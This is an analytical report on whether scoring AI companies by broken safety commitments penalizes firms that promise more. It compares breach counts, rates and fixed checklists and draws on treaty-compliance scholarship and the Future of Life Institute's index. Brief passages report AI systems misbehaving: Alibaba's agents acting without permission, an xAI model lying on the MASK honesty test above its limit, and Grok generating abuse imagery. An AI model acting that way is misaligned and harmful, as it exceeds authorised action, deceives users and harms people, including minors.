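# Do Conduct-Based Scores Penalize AI Companies That Make More Safety Commitments?

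## Safety commitments, conduct scores and the objection to them

A dozen developers of advanced AI models have published documents describing how they will test those models for severe risks, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and what they will do if they find such risks. Most of these commitments are voluntary. Researchers and campaign groups have begun to check whether the companies keep them, and some turn the results into grades or public lists of failures.

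A company can only break a promise it has made, so this kind of checking finds no failures at a company that promises nothing. Suppose one developer makes thirty detailed promises and keeps twenty-seven, while a rival makes none. The first developer has three recorded failures and the rival has none. If readers take the rival's record as a sign of safety, the scoring penalizes the developer that promised more, and the easiest way to improve a score is to promise less. Whether AI companies really face such a penalty depends partly on how the scores are calculated and partly on how companies, readers and courts behave.

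### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. In February 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who set up AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the safety practices of AI companies, divided these frameworks into four parts: thresholds, meaning the levels of capability at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards; evaluations that show whether a model has reached those levels; a plan for what the company does then; and accountability measures, which let other people judge whether the company is doing what it described.

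Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy paired levels of capability with the safeguards each level would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic pledged to pause developing and deploying models if it could not get the safeguards ready before its models reached the next level. It dropped this pledge in February 2026.

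The same 2023 document contains a smaller promise that is easier to follow from start to finish. Anthropic defined ASL-2, for the models it had then, and ASL-3, for the next level of risk. It did not yet define ASL-4, but committed to do so "by the time we reach ASL-3". The rationale is that a company should not handle models at one level of danger before it has worked out how to recognise the next.

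That sentence is a commitment, meaning a public statement that a company will do something or refrain from it. "Promise" and "pledge" mean the same thing here. The commitment is checkable because an outsider who has the successive versions of the policy and the date of the first ASL-3 model can see whether the definition is there. If a company promised only to deploy its AI safely, no outsider could say what would count as breaking that promise.

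The deadline arrived in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely then argued, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), that the policy in force didn't define ASL-4, so Anthropic had released the model without keeping its promise to define that level first. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which were missing. It was also debatable whether the release triggered the promise at all, since Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them.

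A company breaches a commitment when its conduct falls short of one still in force, and withdraws a commitment when it openly removes or weakens it before breaching it. The changelog in Anthropic's policy, which Stein-Perlman had quoted before the release of Claude Opus 4, recorded that the company had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define each level's evaluations ahead of time. On that evidence, Anthropic withdrew the commitment rather than breached it, though it was less open about the change than it could have been. Obsolete noted that the main version history on the company's website did not flag the change, which readers could find only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

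Audiences do not always respect the distinction. Discussing Anthropic's 2026 changes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a company that walks back its promises faces consequences for breaking them, even if they were never hard commitments and even if it had strong reasons.

Silence means making no commitment on a matter, whether or not the company acts well on it. A developer that had never promised to define its risk levels in advance would have had no such commitment to breach or withdraw in May 2025, and Lovely would have had no reason to write an article about it.

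### How publishing a framework became usual

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stein-Perlman judged that about half of the companies met it, including Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed twelve companies with published frameworks by December of that year: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In 2026, Williams and Freund also counted twelve, with Anthropic first.

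Publishing has therefore become normal among leading developers, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the practice. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management initiatives as voluntary.

METR's figures include a small example of the problem. Twenty companies pledged to publish a framework and METR found twelve frameworks, so at least eight of the companies that signed had nothing METR could count. A list of broken promises could include those companies, but it would leave out a developer that never signed or published anything.

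### Three things a rater can score

A rater could start comparing companies by closely reading their published policies, which requires no inside knowledge. Stein-Perlman did this for the frameworks published around the Paris summit and judged them all vague and weak. Microsoft's framework, for example, called for further review and mitigations in response to a dangerous capability, with little detail on what those would be.

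A rater can also score a company on whether it kept its promises. The standard is then the company's own statements, so it differs between companies unless they all signed the same pledge. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies against a shared set of pledges. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of those policies on its Watchtower dashboard.

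A rater can instead set the promises aside and check every company's safety practices against the same list of things a responsible developer ought to do. AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman launched on 30 April 2024 with the post *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, worked roughly this way. The site also had a page listing companies' commitments, but he did not connect it to the scorecard.

In this report, conduct-based scoring means rating a company on what outsiders observe it doing, including whether it keeps its promises, and not only on what its documents say. Actual scorecards often combine policy text, promise-keeping and practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, bases its grades on public policies, research, reporting, company disclosures and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities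 grow* (2026).

The choice matters a good deal to how companies rank, as the ASL-4 promise shows. Someone grading policy texts in 2023 would have given Anthropic credit for an unusually definite commitment. Someone tracking promises in May 2025 would have marked it down for breaking the promise, or at least for withdrawing it. Someone scoring practice would have ranked Anthropic, which had set some thresholds for the next level of danger, above any company that had set none. On the same facts, Anthropic is penalized only when it is judged against its own promise.

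### The objection

Stein-Perlman raised the objection in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Another user had just seen Lovely's article and wondered whether a watchdog should keep a "wall of shame" for companies that backpedal on safety. The idea was that public shaming would discourage backpedalling and lead companies to put somewhat more effort into safety. Lovely, whose LessWrong username is garrison, posted the article there on 23 May 2025, so the exchange took place no earlier than that, and the user's wording suggests that it followed soon after.

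Stein-Perlman replied that he was already tracking such things, but that a wall of shame discourages companies from making nontrivial, falsifiable commitments. He added that a developer with several real commitments, some of them broken, "tends to be better" than one that has never committed to anything. He still thought a watchdog could avoid the problem by presenting its findings with enough nuance, and he offered to advise anyone who wanted to take on the job.

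His two points are separate claims that need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse because he joined them with an "or" in one sentence.

One version of the objection is that the score is unfair because it ranks a developer with many promises and a few failures below one that promised nothing, even though the first is probably safer. This depends on whether companies that promise more also do more. If they do, a list of breaches misleads its readers. If some companies promise freely for the sake of appearances, the list may be recording exactly what it should. Settling the question would require ranking companies by a measure of safety practice that does not depend on promises, then comparing that ranking with the score's.

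The other claim is about incentives. It is that companies will see how the scoring works and respond by cutting commitments, making them vaguer or never making them. Stein-Perlman had argued earlier that when a company identifies a good practice, it should generally announce it as well as adopt it, because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through and may lead other developers to do the same. A badly designed score would put those benefits at risk. Establishing this claim requires evidence that executives notice the scores, that the scores matter enough among a company's other considerations to affect its policies, and that companies do promise less.

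Either claim could be true without the other. An unfair ranking may not change what companies do if nobody there reads it. And even if a list of breaches ranked today's companies correctly, say because the one with the most promises really is the most careless, every company on it would still improve its position by deleting a promise it might fail to keep. The remedies differ too. A note explaining how much each company had promised might fix the unfairness for an attentive reader, but companies would still have an incentive to promise less as long as an extra promise could only lower their score.

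The incentive claim also assumes, like the proposal it was aimed at, that companies care about their reputations. The user who wanted a wall of shame expected companies to care enough to stop backpedalling. A company that cares that much will also hesitate to make promises it might have to take back. It would be odd to accept one effect and rule out the other, though they may not be equally strong.

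A later dispute over Google partly illustrates misordering. Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had published its first safety report on the model almost a month after the public could use it. A critic of the letter replied that Google was at worst the third best developer at publishing test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. Meta and xAI had also made the Seoul commitments, so the case doesn't compare a company that made commitments with companies that made none, but it does show critics targeting a company with a comparatively good record. One defence of the letter was that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations on safety, whereas few people knew of Google's lapse.

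### Vague policies, and why anyone keeps score

Stein-Perlman qualified his objection by saying that clear violations worried him less than the possibility that companies' policies are so weak, vague or opaque that a company can comply with them and still be unsafe. He therefore thought tracking compliance was overrated compared with assessing how well prepared a company is for future risks. When the other user suggested a colour-coded table in which making a promise would at least look better than saying nothing, he called it progress but added that almost all the commitments were too weak to be worth tabulating and that statements about the future are easy to make.

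Stein-Perlman had made the case for this a few months earlier, when he described what he called a maximally lazy framework, written to look like a real safety framework without changing anything the company does. Its thresholds are vague or extremely high, its evaluations are unspecified or poor, its planned response amounts to saying that the company will make the model safe, and it has no accountability measures. He thought such a policy was little better than a promise to deploy AI safely, and that the new frameworks of early 2025 were basically like that. In his view, a stronger policy would include a way to tell whether the safeguards work, such as having a skilled team try to get dangerous help from the protected model. If a company wrote this down and didn't do it, outsiders could point to the broken commitment.

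The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) similarly argues that the companies write the standards they are held to and check their own compliance, and that the standards are largely inadequate. If that is right, a perfect record of kept promises is weak evidence of safety. Violations can still be worth tracking. After the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time, Stein-Perlman himself wrote that the company was breaking its commitments, and the Midas Project has found enough violations to keep a dashboard of them.

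The argument for scoring companies despite these problems is that little else holds them to voluntary promises. As Obsolete pointed out, Anthropic itself judges whether it complies with its policy, and breaking the policy carries no penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation. If nobody checks, the company doesn't risk that damage either. A company that means to keep a promise and one that does not can then publish the same sentence without consequence, and readers cannot tell them apart. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies that make public commitments to disclose how they are meeting them, in a form outsiders can verify. One defender of the letter about Google argued that unless people hold the company to what it said, they set a precedent that AI developers can ignore their safety commitments.

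## How the number and precision of promises change a breach score

The simplest way to hold companies to what they said is to list the promises they broke. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies and their leaders. Tallying such a list by company gives a breach count, or the number of recorded breaches with no adjustment for how much each company had promised. A breach count rises when a company behaves worse, but it also rises for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

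### What goes into a breach count

The number of breaches that an outside rater should expect to record against a company is:

Expected recorded breaches = N × c × (1 − k) × d

N is the number of promises the company has in force, and c is the share of them that outsiders can check. The company keeps a share k of its promises, so multiplying N × c by 1 − k gives the number of checkable promises it breaks. Outsiders detect each of those breaches with probability d, so multiplying by d gives the expected number they detect. "Expected" means an average over many companies with the same four values, so the result can be a fraction. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a company keeps its vague promises as often as its precise ones, and that raters never record a breach that didn't happen.

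Only k describes whether the company does what it said. N depends on how much the company writes, c on how precisely it writes, and d on how much outsiders can see. Because the factors multiply, a company with twice as many promises as its rival, twice the checkable share and twice the chance of detection will have eight times as many recorded breaches, even if the two keep their promises equally often.

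Real values of N are large enough for this to matter. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions, about 59 per pair. The total depends on what counts as one commitment. Zhu included statements of every strength from "must" to "may", and cautioned that splitting one commitment into three can shift a rate calculated from the total. A company cannot break a statement that it "may" do something, so a rater who used Zhu's definition would find a higher N and a lower c than one who counted only firm promises.

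A UK government recommendation supplies a usable test for c. As quoted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), it asks companies to define their risk thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them. Existing frameworks often fail this test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its acceptable level of risk in terms outsiders could verify. Most hedged important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Google DeepMind's framework became less checkable from one version to the next. Its threshold for models that speed up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate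 as an example, but the new version referred only to "historical rates".

Those scores rate what the documents contain and don't estimate c, but they suggest that c is low at most companies. The study of the White House pledges by Wang and colleagues also suggests this. Two of its authors separately judged whether each company had met each part of the pledges, and they agreed in 363 of 480 cases. Ambiguous wording was a main cause of the disagreements.

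A company can have a high k because it is conscientious, because its promises were easy, or because it left itself a way out. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the chief executive reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group, or decide without consulting the group. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) concludes from clauses like these that the framework asks for some safety practices but requires none. The paper also argues that the framework is only a PDF file, which proves little because the same is true of any company's published policy. The clauses are better evidence. A chief executive who overrules the safety group under this framework has not breached it, so the decision does not change OpenAI's k.

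The chance of detecting a breach depends heavily on what a company publishes about itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its evidence came from page 29 of OpenAI's own safety report, where the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its safety framework. Critics would not have had this evidence if OpenAI had not published the report. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

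Precise promises also make breaches easier to detect. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to the Midas Project, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was a number, anyone could compare the model's score with it, whether or not xAI's reply was right.

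Raters have much more information about some companies than others. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond when the Future of Life Institute surveyed nine companies for its grades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) envisages auditors with secure access to non-public information. Such access would probably raise d most at the companies that now disclose least.

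### Four scores for the same two companies

In a hypothetical example, Firm A makes 40 promises, 80% of them checkable. It keeps 90% of its promises, and outsiders detect 75% of its breaches of checkable promises. Firm B makes 5 promises, 20% of them checkable. It keeps 60% of its promises, and outsiders detect 50% of its breaches of checkable promises.

Firm A has 32 checkable promises and breaks 10% of them, or 3.2 on average. Outsiders detect three-quarters of those breaches, so its expected breach count is 2.4. Firm B has one checkable promise, which it has a 40% chance of breaking, and outsiders would notice half the time, so its expected count is 0.2. Firm A therefore looks twelve times as bad, although it is only a quarter as likely to break any given promise. Firm A would have to keep more than 99% of its promises to match Firm B's count.

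An obvious fix is to divide by the number of promises, which gives a breach rate. Firm A's rate is 6% and Firm B's is 4%, so Firm B still scores better. Dividing removes N but leaves c and d, which both favor Firm B. Outsiders catch 60% of the promises Firm A breaks but only 10% of those Firm B breaks.

Dividing instead by the number of checkable promises also removes c. Firm A's rate is now 7.5% and Firm B's is 20%, so Firm A, the more reliable company, ranks first. Both rates are still below the true shares of broken promises, 10% and 40%, because some breaches go unnoticed. The gap is larger for Firm B, which is more secretive.

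A rater could also ignore the promises and score every company against the same fixed checklist of expected practices. Suppose the checklist has 50 practices, each promise corresponds to one of them, and a company carries out the practice whenever it keeps the promise. Firm A carries out 36 practices and scores 72%. Firm B carries out seven, three that it promised and four that it never mentioned, and scores 14%.

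| Scoring rule | Firm A | Firm B | Firm with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach count (lower is better) | 2.4 | 0.2 | B |
| Breaches per promise (lower is better) | 6% | 4% | B |
| Breaches per checkable promise (lower is better) | 7.5% | 20% | A |
| Fixed checklist of 50 practices (higher is better) | 72% | 14% | A |

The checklist scores hold only if the rater can see every practice. If the rater gave credit only where there was evidence, and good practices came to light at the same rate as breaches, Firm A would score 54% and Firm B 7%. Secrecy reduces a company's breach count but lowers its score on this kind of checklist. Wang and colleagues scored this way, giving a zero wherever they found insufficient public evidence, so a company that does good work but says little about it may score poorly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may also underrate companies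 with strong internal practices and sparse documentation.

The example also favors Firm A because every one of its promises matches an item on the list. A list made up mostly of practices Firm A had not promised would narrow the gap.

### Why a breach rate is not a full cure

Suppose Firm A picks half of its checkable promises at random and rewrites them so that nobody can check them. Its breach count falls from 2.4 to 1.2 and its breach rate per promise from 6% to 3%, although its conduct hasn't changed. Its rate per checkable promise stays at 7.5%. But a company trying to improve its score would choose the promises it thought it might break, and then that rate would fall too.

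Dividing by checkable promises creates another problem when a firm has few of them. Firm B has only one, so its published rate will be 0% four times out of five and 100% otherwise. Firm A has 32, and if its breaches are independent of one another, it has only about an 8% chance of having none. In nearly three cases out of four, then, readers would see no breaches for Firm B and at least one for Firm A, even though this rate favours Firm A on average.

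A company with no checkable promises has no breach rate, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published safety frameworks. A rater comparing breach rates under those frameworks would have to leave both companies out or invent scores for them.

Breach rates also give firms a reason to pad their list of promises. Firm A could take ten promises that it is certain to keep and write each one as three. This would raise its total from 40 promises to 60 and lower its breach rate per promise from 6% to 4%, the same as Firm B's. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Frontier AI Auditing* defines as people optimising for a metric once it becomes a compliance target, at the expense of the outcome it was meant to capture.

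Easy promises can inflate a company's score even when no one intends it. Fourteen of the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored got full marks on the White House commitment to watermark AI-generated audio and images or otherwise record where they came from, many of them because they had never built a model that produces audio or images. The average was 92.2% across all sixteen companies but 83.9% among the eight that had built such models. The White House had written one set of pledges for very different businesses, but a company drafting its own framework could choose such easy promises on purpose.

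A rate also treats every breach alike. Google allegedly broke a promise by publishing a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and xAI allegedly broke one by releasing a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty. Each counts as one breach. In *On Compliance*, a study of why states obey treaties, Chayes and Chayes (1993) asked how Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. A simple rate would show that Iraq respected three of five borders, which obscures the fact that it started two wars. A rater can give serious breaches more weight and credit companies for promising more, but both adjustments require judgments about which promises matter.

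### Harder promises and the lesson from treaties

So far the example has treated promises as equally difficult. Suppose instead that 30 of Firm A's promises are easy and it keeps them all, while 10 are hard and it keeps six, for the same 90% overall. Now it makes ten more hard promises, as precise as the rest, and again keeps six. Its overall share of kept promises drops to 84%. Its breach count doubles to 4.8, its rate per promise rises to 9.6% and its rate per checkable promise rises to 12%. Every score based on breaches gets worse, even though the company now carries out 42 of the 50 practices on the checklist, six more than before.

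It could also go the other way and withdraw all its hard promises. All three breach scores would fall to zero.

Scholars of international treaties argued about the same problem in the 1990s. One group, which its critics called the managerial school, held that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. Chayes and Chayes, who belonged to this group, thought that states seldom break treaties in deliberate defiance. More often, they thought, the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or expertise to comply, or the social and economic changes that the treaty requires take time. They argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of overall compliance, which depends on what the treaty protects. On this view, the way to deal with breaches is to settle disputes, provide help and make conduct more transparent, and punishment is mostly irrelevant.

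In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally complied with treaties but disputed what this meant. States choose which treaties to make. If they mostly agree to do things close to what they would have done anyway, they will comply without much enforcement, and their good record will reveal little about how they would behave under a demanding treaty.

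They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether a 75% cut in rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either place. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can't tell from her count what effect the cuts had.

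In their account, musical difficulty corresponds to the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so they suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend before then, and admit that either estimate is crude.

They also used a simple model to explain why deep agreements are harder to keep. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. A larger cut benefits both countries more, but it also increases each country's temptation to cheat, which grows faster than the benefit. In their example, a 5% cut holds if each country expects cheating to bring two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. When countries have little ability to punish cheating,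 they can sustain only shallow treaties.

The historical cases fit this reasonably well. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks largely froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers at existing levels. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems, so a ranking of arms treaties by breach count would put it last. The treaty allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came out at about 36,000.

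These cases don't prove a general rule. The article presents them as counterexamples to the managerial school's claims, not as typical treaties, and it acknowledges that some later arms agreements made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. Still, both sides of the debate give reasons not to rely on a compliance rate. Chayes and Chayes themselves said that the general level of treaty compliance can't be verified empirically, and they mentioned that members of the International Whaling Convention had fully obeyed quotas so generous that the whale population crashed.

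The argument applies only partly to AI companies. The tariff model does not apply directly, because a company that breaks its own safety framework has no treaty partner that can retaliate. But the point about selection requires only that whoever makes a promise also chooses it. A company has more control over that choice than a state does, because it writes its framework alone, while states have to negotiate with one another.

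The White House pledges differed widely in how much they demanded. All sixteen companies met the pledge to report their models' capabilities, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, companies have a market incentive to do anyway. Only Anthropic showed evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A rater who counted each of these as one kept promise would give them equal credit.

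Demanding promises can also make breaches harder to see. Anthropic's old pause pledge could have cost it a great deal commercially. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the pledge created strong pressure to declare that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause, according to the Midas Project. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments. But a company that did give in to that pressure would appear to have kept its promise, and outsiders would need access to its tests to know otherwise.

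### When promising more carries no penalty

If companies have made the same promises and outsiders can observe them equally well, N, c and d are equal. Breach counts then differ only through k, and the company with more breaches keeps its promises less often. A pledge that many companies sign comes close to meeting these conditions, although some signatories will disclose more than others. Such a pledge removes the unfairness among signatories, but companies still have an incentive not to sign.

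A company that keeps every checkable promise has a breach count of zero whether it made 5 promises or 500. How much credit it deserves depends on how much those promises required of it. Under a fixed checklist, making a promise does not directly affect the score.

Precise promises need not lead to more breaches either, if the risk of detection changes conduct. Between 1954 and 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but Downs and colleagues report that discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Regulators then required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. In the formula, c and d went up, but k went up so much that breaches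 fell. The managerial school credited transparency, while Downs and colleagues also credited the threat of detention. If they are right, AI companies will respond to detection in the same way only if getting caught hurts them.

A higher breach count can also correctly identify the worse company. A hypothetical Firm C might make the same 40 promises as Firm A, with the same precision and openness, but keep only 30% of them. Its breach count would be 16.8 against Firm A's 2.4, and it would carry out 12 of the 50 practices against Firm A's 36. Firm C could also do worse than a quiet company. If Firm B carried out 20 practices that it had never promised, instead of four, it would score 46% on the checklist against Firm C's 24%, and its breach count of 0.2 would correctly rank it above Firm C.

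We can't tell how common companies like Firm C are by counting the promises in a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five they considered leaders in AI capability. One explanation they offer is that the leaders could learn from the others. Another is that companies with less capable models face less pressure to implement what they publish, so they risk little by publishing ambitious documents.

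A fixed checklist has a limitation here too, because it doesn't show how many promises a company broke. Firm C scores 24% on it and the original Firm B scores 14%, even though Firm C broke 28 of its 40 promises. That ranking is right as a comparison of how many safety practices each company has in place, but someone deciding whether to believe Firm C's next promise would also need to know how many it had broken.

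## How current AI scorecards treat companies that promise little

Most published scorecards for AI companies are more like a fixed checklist than a count of broken commitments. Their makers give points for evidence of particular practices or policies, so a company that promises little usually scores badly. But several scorecards cover only companies that signed a pledge or published a framework, so a company can stay off those by doing neither.

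The broadest current scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers regardless of what they have promised. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House pledges, and Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated only companies that had published a safety framework. When the Seoul commitments came due in February 2025, the Midas Project ran a tracker with verdicts on the companies that had signed them.

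| Scorecard | Who gets a score | What silence earns | What a broken promise costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Nine leading developers | A low grade, at the reviewers' discretion | No set deduction |
| White House pledges | 16 signatories | Zero where a signatory publishes no evidence; no score for a company that never signed | At most the point for that part of the pledge |
| SaferAI ratings | 12 companies with frameworks | Zero for anything a framework leaves out; no score for a company without a framework | Nothing |
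| Seoul tracker | Signatories | No verdict for a company that never signed | An unfavorable verdict |

### How the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using public sources and its survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, which converted to points from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

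Since the indicators have no fixed weights, no rule sets how much a company's grade drops for making no promise or for breaking one. Readers have to infer both penalties from the grades and the reviewers' comments.

| Company | Published framework | Overall score | Safety Frameworks grade | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C |
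| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

In the Safety Frameworks domain, all five companies with a framework scored higher than all four without one. Reviewers gave those four a little credit for signing outside pledges, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic", and gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little more for having dedicated safety teams. But xAI gained little from having a weak framework. Its D was only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba got without a framework. Reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company names nobody with the authority to act on them.

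Companies also lose points for silence elsewhere in the index. Half of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or answering the institute's own survey. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official reports are truthful. This favors companies that publish a lot, since reviewers give their reports the benefit of the doubt and have nothing to credit when a company publishes little.

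Companies lose points on the index for staying silent, but that doesn't mean it ranks them correctly. A domain that assesses published frameworks will favor companies that have published one, and those companies might only be better at writing documents.

### Comparing the grades for actual harms

The Current Harms domain offers a partial check because it covers models' performance on safety benchmarks and reported harm from companies' products. The institute describes the domain's subject as "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". If the companies with frameworks were only better at writing, they should not score higher than the others in this domain.

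Their lead shrinks but doesn't disappear. Anthropic again has the highest grade, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than Meta, and xAI gets the same F as Mistral.

Five companies have a framework and four don't, which makes 20 possible pairs of one company with a framework and one without. The company with a framework has the better Safety Frameworks grade in all 20 pairs. Its Current Harms grade is better in 13 pairs, worse in five and the same in two. The gap between the two groups' average grades is about 1.6 points on Safety Frameworks and about 0.5 on Current Harms.

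Harmful conduct can lower a company's rank in the index whether or not the company promised to avoid it. xAI's letter grades equalled or beat Z.ai's in five of the six domains, but xAI ranks below Z.ai overall because of its F for Current Harms. Reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to create nude images of others, including minors.

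Promises have some influence even on these grades. One indicator in the domain covers military use of AI, including companies' policies on it, and Anthropic got credit for its "good hard red lines" on matters such as domestic surveillance. Anthropic was also the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly weighed, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral all pursue defense work and xAI has said it will do so "without ideological constraints". A company with stated limits thus drew more criticism than one that rejected them. The limits are a less likely reason for this than the reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran, which the reviewers also raised. But the published comments don't show how much each contributed to the criticism.

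Scores also depend on how visible a company's failures are. Meta's grade partly reflects a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and lawsuits over self-harm and wrongful deaths counted against OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies with many users in countries where people sue and journalists investigate will have more recorded incidents than equally careless companies elsewhere. This may explain some of the Chinese companies' advantage over Meta. It can't explain all of it, since reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than they expected and thought it had dealt properly with an incident in which its AI agents acted without permission.

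Meta and Z.ai show that a company can publish a framework and still get a worse grade for harm than a company without one. Mistral and DeepSeek show that promising little doesn't guarantee a good grade on any of these measures. But nine companies are far too few to establish whether those that promise more are generally safer. If Meta had received a C for Current Harms instead of a D-, companies with frameworks would have come out ahead in 16 of the 20 pairings with companies without one, instead of 13.

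The groups also differ by country, since all five companies with frameworks are American, while three of the four without them are Chinese and the fourth is French. The institute told its reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. For example, Chinese law requires security assessments before some AI services launch, so a Chinese company and an American one could take the same precaution, the first because the law requires it and the second because it promised to. Isolating the effect of promising would require comparing companies of similar size in the same country that differ mainly in how much they have promised.

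### What broken and withdrawn promises cost in the index

The institute gave its reviewers grading sheets on safety frameworks that mostly summarize the companies' current texts. The sheets list the risks each framework covers, the thresholds it sets, the safeguards it describes and who makes decisions. A promise that a company has withdrawn is therefore hard to distinguish in these summaries from one it never made.

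The reviewers knew anyway that companies had backed away from earlier commitments. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel made similar complaints about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the results, the reviewer Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies had retreated from commitments to release systems only with appropriate safety measures. The first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse its change to the pause pledge. Mistral had no framework of its own with such a pledge to withdraw, so the first recommendation to Mistral is to publish a framework.

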